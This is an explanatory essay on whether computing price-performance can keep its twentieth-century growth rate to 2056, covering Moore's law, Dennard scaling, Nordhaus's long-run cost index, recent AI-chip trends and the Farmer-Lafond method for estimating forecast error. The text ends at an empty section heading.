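# Can Computing Keep Growing at Its Twentieth-Century Pace for Thirty More Years, and What Would Society Have to Prepare?

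## How fast did computing improve in the twentieth century?

Between 1945 and the early 2000s, the cost of a calculation halved roughly every year and a half. Can computing keep improving at that pace from 2026 to 2056? If it did, and this brought lasting change to how people live and work, what would governments, schools and universities have to prepare?

For most of history people did their own computing, transforming numbers by a set procedure with pencil and paper or an abacus, and desk calculators began to sell in large numbers only in the 1890s. Electronic machines followed in the 1940s. ENIAC, which the US War Department announced in February 1946, used vacuum tubes as switches and ran about a thousand times as fast as the mechanical relay machines before it (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011, *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*). In the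 late 1950s engineers began to replace tubes with transistors, which are small solid switches. They then learned to make many transistors on one piece of silicon (an integrated circuit, or chip), and in 1971 they fitted a whole processor onto a single chip. Specialists now call the amount of calculation available or used *compute*. They often count it in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

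### Four measures of progress

People use the phrase "computing power" for four quantities that grow for different reasons.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes manufacturing, and a chip with twice the transistors need not run twice as fast or cost the same.

The pace in the opening question refers to growth in *price-performance*, the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. The standard long-run estimate comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) put the average improvement since 1945 at 45 per cent a year.

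*Energy efficiency* is the number of calculations a computer does per joule of electricity. Koomey and colleagues combined performance figures, most of them Nordhaus's, with measurements of the power each computer drew at full load. They found that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. The close match between the two studies' rates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share so much performance data. Koomey later re-examined the more recent years in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000.

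*Computing capacity* is the total calculation rate of all machines in use or sold. It can grow even when chips do not improve, because people can buy more of them. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, estimated that the world's installed machines could carry out 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986 and 196 billion billion in 2007. Over that period, the capacity of general-purpose computers such as PCs, servers and phones grew by 61 per cent a year. The capacity of chips with one fixed job, such as graphics processors and the controllers inside appliances, grew by 86 per cent a year, although the study's inventory of these chips was incomplete. For AI hardware, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, reflecting both spending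 and better chips.

### Reading a growth rate

All four quantities have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same proportion each year. A quantity that starts at x(0) reaches x(0) · e^(rt) after t years, where e is about 2.718 and r is the *logarithmic growth rate*. It doubles every 0.693 / r years. The everyday *compound rate*, the proportion by which the quantity grows in a year, is e^r − 1.

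Nordhaus's 45 per cent is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to a compound rate of 57 per cent a year (e^0.45 = 1.57). At that rate, computing doubles every 0.693 / 0.45 = 1.54 years and improves by a factor of e^27, or about 530 billion, over sixty years. Treating the 45 per cent as a compound rate would give 1.45^60, or about 4.8 billion, which is too low by a factor of 110. Nordhaus prefers logarithmic rates because they treat rises and falls alike. If a price halves every year, it falls at a logarithmic rate of 69.3 per cent, and the quantity one dollar buys rises at the same rate. In compound terms, the price falls by 50 per cent a year and the quantity rises by 100 per cent.

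On one footing, the four measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Years | Doubling time (years) | Logarithmic rate per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2006 | 1.8 | 39% | Koomey and colleagues |
| Price-performance | 1945–2006 | 1.5 | 45% | Nordhaus |
| Energy efficiency | 1946–2009 | 1.6 | 44% | Koomey and colleagues |
| Capacity, general-purpose machines | 1986–2007 | 1.5 | 48% | Hilbert and López |

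The four grew at similar rates, so people understandably treat them as one thing. For several decades, shrinking transistors drove much of the growth in all four.

### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), the article that gave Moore's law its name. His argument was about cost. A package holding one piece of silicon costs much the same whether it contains ten components or forty, so adding components makes each one cheaper, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any date, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore estimated that this number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as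 much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for the trend. The Computer History Museum's *1965* page describes a line through five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

The trend held for the full ten years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, examined the sources of this growth to see whether it could continue. He attributed a factor of about 20 since 1959 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines. Together these explained a factor of 640 out of a total of 65,000. He attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to clever design that wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring. He judged that this source was nearly used up, with at most another factor of four to come. With only larger chips and finer lines left to drive growth, he forecast that doubling would slow to about every two years by the end of the decade.

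Popular accounts often describe Moore's law as a doubling of computer performance every 18 months. Koomey and colleagues note that Moore never said this, although it fits the record of personal computers well. Nordhaus wrongly attributes an 18-month forecast to the 1975 paper. Koomey and colleagues also cite Ethan Mollick's argument that the law was partly self-fulfilling, because the industry's engineers used it to set the pace of their work. If Mollick is right, part of the steadiness came from companies sharing a target, and no law of physics guarantees that they will keep doing so.

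### Why smaller transistors were also faster and cooler

Packing more components onto a chip would have been of limited use if the chip overheated. Moore suggested in 1965 that shrinking a circuit would let it run faster for the same power per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) worked out the rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They proposed dividing a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, κ (kappa), and multiplying by κ the concentration of the impurity atoms that set the silicon's electrical behaviour. The electric field inside the device then stays the same, and the smaller transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the larger one. They tested this with κ = 5, comparing a conventional device with one a fifth of the size, and the measured curves nearly coincided once they had rescaled the axes.

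The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical value of κ for a single generation.

- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so about twice as many fit on a chip of the same size and cost.
- Each one switches κ times as fast, a gain of 40 per cent.
- The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance (the charge the circuit must move for each volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by κ and voltage squared by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, or about 2.7.

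If a chip fits twice as many transistors into the same area, and each switches 1.4 times as fast using 1/2.7 as much energy per switch, heat per unit of area stays about the same, because 2 × 1.4 × 1/2.7 is about 1. The chip does roughly 2.7 times as much switching for the same power and the same money. This is Dennard scaling, and it explains how one engineering programme could raise transistor counts, price-performance and energy efficiency together.

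In practice, chip makers held the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so power density rose instead of staying flat as the theory predicted. Thinner wires also have more resistance, and Dennard and colleagues noted that signals crossing a long wire would not speed up along with the transistors. They also identified a more fundamental problem. How sharply the current falls when a transistor switches off depends on temperature and hardly at all on size, so transistors designed for lower voltages leak more current when they are off. This leakage mattered little in 1974, but it helped end Dennard scaling around 2005.

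Shrinking transistors cannot account for all of the century's improvement in computing. Koomey and colleagues estimate that vacuum-tube computers doubled their energy efficiency every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958, as engineers made the tubes smaller and the currents lower. Nordhaus's data matter because any account of the long trend has to cover several technologies in succession.

### Two centuries of prices

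Nordhaus compared computing devices with a person calculating by hand. He collected 253 devices for which he could find at least a price and basic performance figures, from the nineteenth-century arithmometer, a calculator the size of an upright piano, to the personal computers of 2006. On his scale, a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in eighty has a computing power of one.

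No single test suits both a clerk and a modern PC, so Nordhaus chained several together. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time they took to add. For the middle of the century, he used counts of instructions per second and formulas by the engineers Hans Moravec and Kenneth Knight, which combine calculating speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine can handle. For recent decades, he used benchmarks, which are sets of standard programs timed on each machine. He linked the tests through conversion scales and reference machines, such as the VAX 11-780 minicomputer, which he rated at about 150 million times the speed of hand calculation.

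Nordhaus converted speed into cost by spreading the price of each device over its life, assuming a 10 per cent real interest rate, 10 per cent depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. He then added operating costs and adjusted for inflation. These assumptions are crude, but an error of 10 or 20 per cent matters little when computing improved by a factor of trillions. The early data are a bigger concern. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the performance and price figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

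A long chained index can also become inaccurate, because small errors at each link multiply. To test for this, Nordhaus had a colleague run a short program on an ordinary Dell PC with a 1.7 GHz processor. It did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Those times imply that the PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. That 15 per cent gap is very small for an index spanning eleven factors of ten. But the test covers only addition and multiplication, so it does not show whether the index is accurate for the harder tasks in the later benchmarks.

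Nordhaus warns that a proper index would weight each task by its economic importance, which no benchmark does. The SPEC suite, a standard test for PCs, gives a simulation of quantum chromodynamics (the physics of quarks) about the same weight as word processing. The measured rate of improvement also depends on the test. Over eleven months in 1998 and 1999, thirty PCs improved by 24 per cent a year on one commercial benchmark and by 38 per cent on another. From 1992 to 2002, performance on a PC benchmark called WorldBench, adjusted for price, improved by 52 per cent a year, compared with 62 per cent in Nordhaus's index. He suspects that the measured trend over the very long run is too low, because prices cannot reflect tasks that earlier machines could not do at all.

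Buyers saw slower gains than these. Official US price indexes for computers fell by roughly 18 to 31 per cent a year over various periods after 1969, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for Nordhaus's cost of computing. One reason is that most of a computer's price is for things other than the processor, such as disks, cases and assembly, which did not get cheaper nearly as fast. In late 2005, for example, an 809-dollar Dell contained a 218-dollar processor.

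### Very unequal decades

From 1850 to 2006, raw computing power rose about 2 trillion-fold. The cost per calculation fell 7 trillion-fold after inflation and 73 trillion-fold relative to wages. A million calculations done by hand cost about $500 in 2006 dollars.

Almost all of the gain came after the Second World War. Nordhaus finds that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved on the skilled clerk by a factor of perhaps ten. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator at addition in a Tokyo contest, averaging 75 seconds against 120. A statistical test for a change of trend gives 1944 as the most likely year, though the years on either side fit the data about as well. Jim Gray's *What Next?* (1999), a list of research goals for computing, also describes a sharp change in the 1950s, when the doubling time of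 price-performance fell from about seven years to 2.3.

Nordhaus estimated a separate rate for each decade after the break. His estimates are in the second column below, and the other figures are calculated from them using the arithmetic above.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Time for cost to halve (years) | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 | 91-fold |
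| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 | 440-fold |

"The twentieth-century rate" is an average of very unequal decades, and only the first two had rates close to 45 per cent. The gain in the ten years after 1985 was nearly two hundred times the gain in the ten years before, so a forecast made in 1985 from the previous decade's growth would have been too low by that factor by 1995. The statistical evidence for the 1985 speed-up is strong, but the evidence for a slowdown in 1975 is weaker. When Nordhaus compares the typical machine of each decade instead, the slow period begins in the 1960s. He could not establish its timing or its cause.

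The average depends on whose figures one uses. Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier draft with 187 devices, gave close to 50 per cent a year since 1940. The draft's totals make sense only as compound rates, and 50 per cent compound is 41 per cent logarithmic, slightly below the 45 per cent of 2007. In *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), AI Impacts compares Nordhaus with three other long-run estimates and suspects that all four draw on overlapping sources. One of them, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, also has a slow stretch in the 1970s and 1980s followed by an acceleration. Their data show a tenfold gain in instructions per second per dollar every 5.6 years, a logarithmic rate of 41 per cent a year. In FLOP/s per dollar, the unit now used for AI hardware, the tenfold gain took 7.7 years, or 30 per cent a year. Over thirty years, the difference between 45 and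 30 per cent amounts to a factor of ninety.

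## Has that pace held since 2000?

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, about when the mechanism behind much of its growth stopped working. Since then, the four measures have grown at different rates. Transistor counts and energy efficiency have grown more slowly than they did in the twentieth century. For AI chips, most estimates of annual growth in price-performance are between 30 and 50 per cent, compared with Nordhaus's compound rate of 57 per cent. The total capacity of AI chips has grown far faster, largely because companies have bought many more of them.

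### Why processors stopped getting faster

Until the early 2000s, chip makers sped up programs largely by raising the *clock frequency*, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Dennard scaling let them do this without extra heat, as long as they lowered the supply voltage with each generation of chips. Around 2005, they could no longer lower it much.

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. The supply voltage has to be well above that threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so designers who lower the supply voltage must lower the threshold too. But a lower threshold lets more current leak through the transistor when it is off, roughly ten times more for each tenth of a volt. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) names leakage and the threshold voltage as the factors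 that Dennard's rule overlooked, and dates the rule's breakdown to about 2006. *Evolution, Challenges, and Optimization in Computer Architecture* (2024) similarly reports that engineers could not reduce the voltage further without losing performance.

If engineers shrink transistors by the usual factor of 1.4 but keep the voltage fixed, twice as many still fit in the same area. The energy per switch falls only with the capacitance, by a factor of 1.4 instead of the 2.7 possible when the voltage shrinks too. If each transistor also runs 1.4 times as fast, the heat per unit of area rises by a factor of 2 × 1.4 / 1.4, so it doubles with every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by 40 per cent, and part of the chip has to sit idle at any moment to keep the rest from overheating.

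The loss compounds, so five generations, roughly a decade, would once have multiplied the switching done per joule by about 156 but multiply it by only about 5 with the voltage fixed. Koomey measured efficiency doubling every 2.6 years after 2000, or 14-fold a decade, so engineers evidently found other savings, but far from enough to make up the difference.

Clock speeds hit what engineers call the power wall at around 4 GHz, or four billion steps a second. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of it. Chipmakers then used the extra transistors to put several complete processors, or *cores*, on one chip. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes core counts rising from one to 16, 32 or more.

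A faster clock speeds up every program, while extra cores help only programs whose work can be divided. If a program can split 95 per cent of its work, 32 cores run it about 12.5 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast. Programmers had to rewrite much of their older software to benefit from extra cores. The consortium behind the SPEC benchmarks reworked much of its 2017 suite to account for the shift to multiple cores. According to the technology site ServeTheHome, the 2026 edition needed no comparable overhaul because processor design had changed much less since 2017.

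Growth in the performance of the largest machines slowed too. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) cites a 2015 study by the compilers of the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, which found a slowdown beginning in 2008. Later researchers attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. The 2015 study covered only machines built from one kind of processor, so it leaves out the mixed designs that now lead the list, in which graphics chips do most of the arithmetic.

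### Are transistor counts still doubling every two years?

Moore's law does not depend on Dennard scaling, since chipmakers can keep adding transistors even if they cannot run them all at full speed. The doubling continued for a while, and the best evidence on whether it still does comes from a processor database that Koomey's firm has built with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presented the database's first results in October 2026, ahead of a full release planned for the SC26 supercomputing conference in November.

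The main chart plots the geometric mean of transistor counts in CPUs, the general-purpose processors in PCs and servers, for each year from 1975 to 2025. A few chips with very high counts skew this mean less than they would an ordinary average. Koomey compared the record with a line that doubles every two years, a roughly 34-million-fold increase over the half century, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

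That conclusion applies to the typical CPU. The chart does not include graphics chips or other AI hardware, where much of the industry's money now goes. Slower doubling is still growth, but it removes the simplest argument for projecting the old rate forward, which is that the transistor trend has never slowed.

### Calculations per joule

Energy efficiency slowed earlier and more clearly. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* reports that the long fall in energy per operation is flattening as current transistors approach the least energy that silicon designs can practically use.

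Energy efficiency has improved a little faster in AI chips than in the general record, though published figures disagree. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts the gain at roughly 40 per cent a year and the doubling time at about 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because efficiency growing by 40 per cent a year doubles in about two years, the doubling time Rahman gives in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. The overview's own example supports a slower rate. Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, a gain of 32 per cent a year, which doubles efficiency in two and a half years. At any of these rates, efficiency is growing more slowly than it did on average in the twentieth century.

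### What a dollar buys in AI chips

Most AI calculation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which have many simple arithmetic units working side by side. AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and this work can be split almost perfectly among the units, so the limit on many-core CPUs matters much less for these chips. If the old pace has survived anywhere, it is most likely in these chips.

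Growth over the longer record has been slower than the twentieth-century pace. Epoch AI collected data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and divided each one's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic (a *bit* is a binary digit, and numbers with more bits are more precise) by its price. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95 per cent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is compound growth of 33 per cent a year. For the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years. That difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that part of it came from laboratories moving to better GPUs over time.

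These results contradicted a more optimistic rule of thumb from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of a 25-fold gain every five years, or 90 per cent a year. More recent figures for AI hardware match the slower trend. When Epoch AI launched its hardware database, it found that leading chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and in its 2026 overview it still reports a doubling every two and a half years since the early 2010s.

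Epoch AI's newest series reaches a higher figure by measuring what buyers got for their money. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the computing performance of all the units sold of 24 chip models and divided the total by the amount spent, in constant 2025 dollars. This weights each model by its share of spending, so an excellent chip that hardly anyone buys has almost no effect on the average.

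Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that can do 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers, gets the same score either way. Without this adjustment, makers could seem to double a chip's performance by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

On this measure, a dollar bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion in late 2025. The fitted trend is 49 per cent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Nordhaus's 57 per cent falls inside that interval, so the data are compatible with an unbroken twentieth-century pace, but also with a much slower one.

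| Chips and measure | Period | Doubling time (years) | Compound rate per year | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, Nordhaus's index | 1945–2006 | 1.5 | 57% | 90-fold |
| 470 GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2006–2021 | 2.5 | 33% | 17-fold |
| GPUs common in AI research, 32-bit arithmetic | 2006–2021 | 2.1 | 40% | 28-fold |
| AI chips sold, bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 49% | 54-fold |

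The recent trend depends heavily on one product change, from Nvidia's H100 to its next generation, Blackwell. Until mid-2024, when the H100 accounted for most spending, price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year. The H100's estimated price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Blackwell's GB200 and GB300 chips offer about 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and by the last quarter of 2025 they accounted for 79 per cent of spending. After mid-2024, average price-performance roughly doubled each year. Because the record is so short, the estimated growth rate depends on the method used. The first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40 per cent a year, nine points below the fitted trend.

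Prices add another uncertainty. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon designed their chips, the TPU and Trainium, mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This raises the measured performance per dollar of both companies' chips, and Google's TPU v6e appears to deliver more than two and a half times the average. The effect on the growth rate is smaller. For the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold between the first and last quarters, against 2.5-fold for all chips, so cheap in-house chips did not create the rise. Epoch AI plans to adjust its TPU prices now that Google sells to outside companies.

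Chip prices also leave out much of what buyers pay for. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, excludes electricity, cooling and buildings. Another Epoch AI comparison includes the cost of the server and its connections by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight. Progress looks slower for whole systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year. At those rates, performance per dollar grows by about 26 per cent a year.

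### Gains that designers can make only once

A comparison of two Nvidia chips over a longer period seems to support the higher rate. In constant dollars, the GB300, launched in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, launched in 2016. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is growth of 49 per cent a year over nine years, the same as the trend from 2023 to 2025.

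The size of the gain depends on the kind of arithmetic. The table below uses the same 5.5-fold rise in price and the speeds that Epoch AI lists for the P100 and for Blackwell Ultra, the processor in the GB300.

| Arithmetic | P100 (operations per second) | Blackwell Ultra (operations per second) | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Gain per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 9.3 trillion | 80 trillion | 9-fold | 1.6-fold | 5% |
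| Best 16-bit | 19 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 130-fold | 24-fold | 42% |
| Bit-operations, best format | – | – | 200-fold | 37-fold | 49% |

A dollar spent on Nvidia's flagship chip bought only about 60 per cent more ordinary 32-bit arithmetic in 2025 than in 2016. The industry could have achieved more, but Nvidia chose to devote most of each new chip to other circuits, and the larger gains came from those.

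Some of the growth came from specialised circuits. In 2017 Nvidia introduced *tensor cores* on its V100 chip, which multiply and add whole blocks of numbers in one step instead of one pair at a time. They did 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as the V100's ordinary units. On the H100 of 2022, they were more than seven times as fast as the ordinary units. Tensor cores help only with the kind of matrix multiplication that AI uses.

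The other source was shorter numbers. AI developers found that their models tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so common formats shrank from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 or 4. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do, so going from 32 bits to 4 multiplies it by about eight. Adjusting for length does not remove all of this gain from Epoch AI's series. A circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length, so the area that does one 16-bit multiplication might do four at 8 bits, which would double its score in bit-operations. This probably explains why the GB300's gain is larger in bit-operations than in 16-bit arithmetic.

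Specialisation and shorter number formats account for between a third and three-fifths of the growth in AI performance per chip, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's overview puts the total growth at about 60 per cent a year since 2015. Its estimates of growth without tensor cores and special formats range from 20 to 36 per cent a year, for different sets of chips.

A number format can shrink from 32 bits to 4 only once, and Epoch AI judges that designers have already captured most of the easy gains. Specialisation may have further to go, since makers could build chips for one kind of model, but each step narrows the range of programs that benefit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls specialisation a viable path to better performance "at least temporarily". Extending the 49 per cent trend for decades means assuming that new transistors or some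 other source of improvement will replace both smaller number formats and specialisation.

### How much of the growth in capacity is spending?

Capacity is the only measure that has clearly grown faster than its twentieth-century pace. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, well above the rates that Hilbert and López measured up to 2007. Growth was faster still in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when the success of ChatGPT led to a rush to buy H100s. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the figures include sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

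Capacity sold equals the money spent multiplied by the performance each dollar buys. If price-performance grows by 49 per cent a year and capacity by 150 per cent, spending must be growing by about 68 per cent, because 1.49 × 1.68 is about 2.5. At those rates, spending accounts for a little over half of the growth in capacity. That share shifted sharply from year to year in Epoch AI's sales figures for 2023 to 2025.

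| Change from the year before | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Capacity sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

In 2024, about 85 per cent of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from buyers spending more. In 2025, with Blackwell on the market, that share fell to about 43 per cent. These figures measure compute in bit-operations. Epoch AI estimates that, measured as an equivalent number of H100 chips, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and the total stock tripled.

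Peak arithmetic speed may understate what the newest chips add, because running an AI model also depends on how quickly a chip can move data to and from its memory and to other chips. In November 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Spending cannot raise capacity indefinitely, as better chips can, because each increase takes a larger share of somebody's income. If spending on AI chips levelled off while price-performance kept growing at 49 per cent a year, the capacity sold each quarter would take 1.7 years to double instead of nine months.

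## What would thirty more years at that pace produce, and how far can the projection be trusted?

If price-performance kept growing at its post-1945 average, it would be about 730,000 times as high in 2056 as in 2026. A calculation that costs $1 million today would then cost about $1.40. Growth rates from other periods give very different results. The table below extends five rates to 2056, three from Nordhaus's index of all computers and two for AI chips.

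| Rate extended to 2056 | Growth per year | Gain over thirty years | Cost in 2056 of a calculation that costs $1 million in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, 1975–1985 | 21.6% logarithmic | 650-fold | $1,500 |
| AI chips, a middling estimate | 37% compound | 12,600-fold | $79 |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% compound | 157,000-fold | $6.40 |
| All computers, 1945–2006 | 45% logarithmic | 730,000-fold | $1.40 |
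| All computers, 1985–1995 | 74.3% logarithmic | 4.8 billion-fold | 0.02 cents |

The largest gain is more than seven million times the smallest, although the two are based on growth rates from neighbouring decades. Even a single recent trend gives a wide range. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the AI chips sold since 2023 runs from 36 to 66 per cent a year, or from 10,000-fold to 4 million-fold over thirty years. The result depends largely on the choice of base period, so it helps to know how wrong such forecasts have usually been.

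### How the error grows with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in a trend forecast should be and tested the result against the histories of 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*, which changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size K. For transistors the drift is −0.50 and K is 0.24, so the cost falls by between 23 and 52 per cent in about two years out of three.

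The more common method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extend it, which treats every departure from the line as temporary. In a random walk, departures last. If costs fall less than usual one year, the next forecast starts from that higher cost and does not assume a return to the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

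Even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would miss, because the shocks pile up. Independent shocks partly cancel, so after h years their combined variance (the square of the typical error) is h × K². In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift as the average of the m yearly changes on record, and that average has a variance of K²/m. A mistake in the drift repeats itself every year and never cancels, so over h years it adds h² × K²/m. The total variance is K² × A, where

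A = h + h²/m.

When a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated drift adds more to the forecast error than the shocks do. The 49 per cent trend for AI chips is based on less than three years of sales. For a thirty-year forecast, A is 330 with three yearly changes in the record and 54 with 37.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with *hindcasts*, which are forecasts of past years made using only earlier data. The technologies included ethylene, beer, solar panels, DNA sequencing and memory chips. For each technology at each past date, they estimated the drift from the previous six years of data and forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes. They divided each error by K and the square root of A so that they could compare, for example, a five-year forecast for beer with a fifteen-year forecast for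 memory chips.

The errors grew with the horizon at the rate the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to *autocorrelation*, the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones, which makes shocks cancel less. They added a parameter θ (theta), which is zero for independent shocks and larger when shocks persist. A value of 0.63 reproduced the observed errors, while averaging the separate estimates for each technology gave only 0.25. Longer histories also produced better forecasts, up to sixteen yearly changes, the most they could usefully test. This suggests that most of the technologies improved at fairly steady rates.

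The choice of sample makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They based this on each technology's full cost history, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled was therefore less likely to stay in the test. Even among the technologies that remained, progress was slightly slower than forecast beyond eleven years.

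The hindcasts also stop at twenty years. Farmer and Lafond chose that limit, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because there is less data at longer horizons. Going by the lengths they list, only five of the 53 series are long enough to test a thirty-year forecast made from six years of data, and three of those are for milk, magnesium and aluminium.

### Thirty years of cheaper transistors

Transistor cost is the longest hardware series in the set, with 38 years of data. If the natural log of cost keeps drifting by −0.50 a year, the median forecast after thirty years is a 3.3 million-fold (e^15) fall.

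The error is 0.24 × √54.3, or about 1.77 on the logarithmic scale. Because the noise level is estimated from 37 changes, a 95 per cent range extends about 2.03 times that far on either side. That distance is 3.59, which corresponds to a factor of e^3.59, or about 36. If the shocks are independent, the cost should therefore fall by between 90,000-fold and 120 million-fold.

To allow for autocorrelation, Farmer and Lafond replace A with

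[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

For transistors this raises A from 54 to 79 if θ is 0.25, and to 101 if θ is 0.63.

| Autocorrelation | 95 per cent range around the median | Low end of the fall in cost | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | factor of 36 either way | 90,000-fold | 120 million-fold |
| Average across technologies (θ = 0.25) | factor of 75 | 44,000-fold | 250 million-fold |
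| Value that fits the hindcasts (θ = 0.63) | factor of 130 | 24,000-fold | 440 million-fold |

The last row has the best support because it reproduces the errors of real forecasts. Its range is very wide but may still be too narrow. GPU price-performance grew by 33 per cent a year between 2006 and 2021, and thirty years at that rate would give only a 5,200-fold gain, well below the lowest gain in the table. Transistor cost and GPU price-performance are different quantities, but the range should not make a rate that the industry sustained for fifteen years look so improbable.

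The likely reason is that the calculation gives each technology one drift for all time. A *structural break*, a lasting change in the rate, causes much larger forecast errors than ordinary shocks do. Suppose the transistor drift held at −0.50 for ten years and then halved. The total fall would be e^10, or 22,000-fold, 150 times smaller than the median and just outside the widest range. Computing has had breaks of that size before. In Nordhaus's figures, the yearly gain fell by two-fifths between the decade before 1975 and the decade after it, then more than tripled.

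Farmer and Lafond left trend breaks out of their equations, but breaks in the 53 histories enlarged the hindcast errors, so the value of 0.63 partly allows for them. They think breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting, and their evidence supports this for horizons of up to twenty years. Over thirty years a technology's trend has more time to break, and the record contains almost no cases to check.

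### Does progress come with time or with production?

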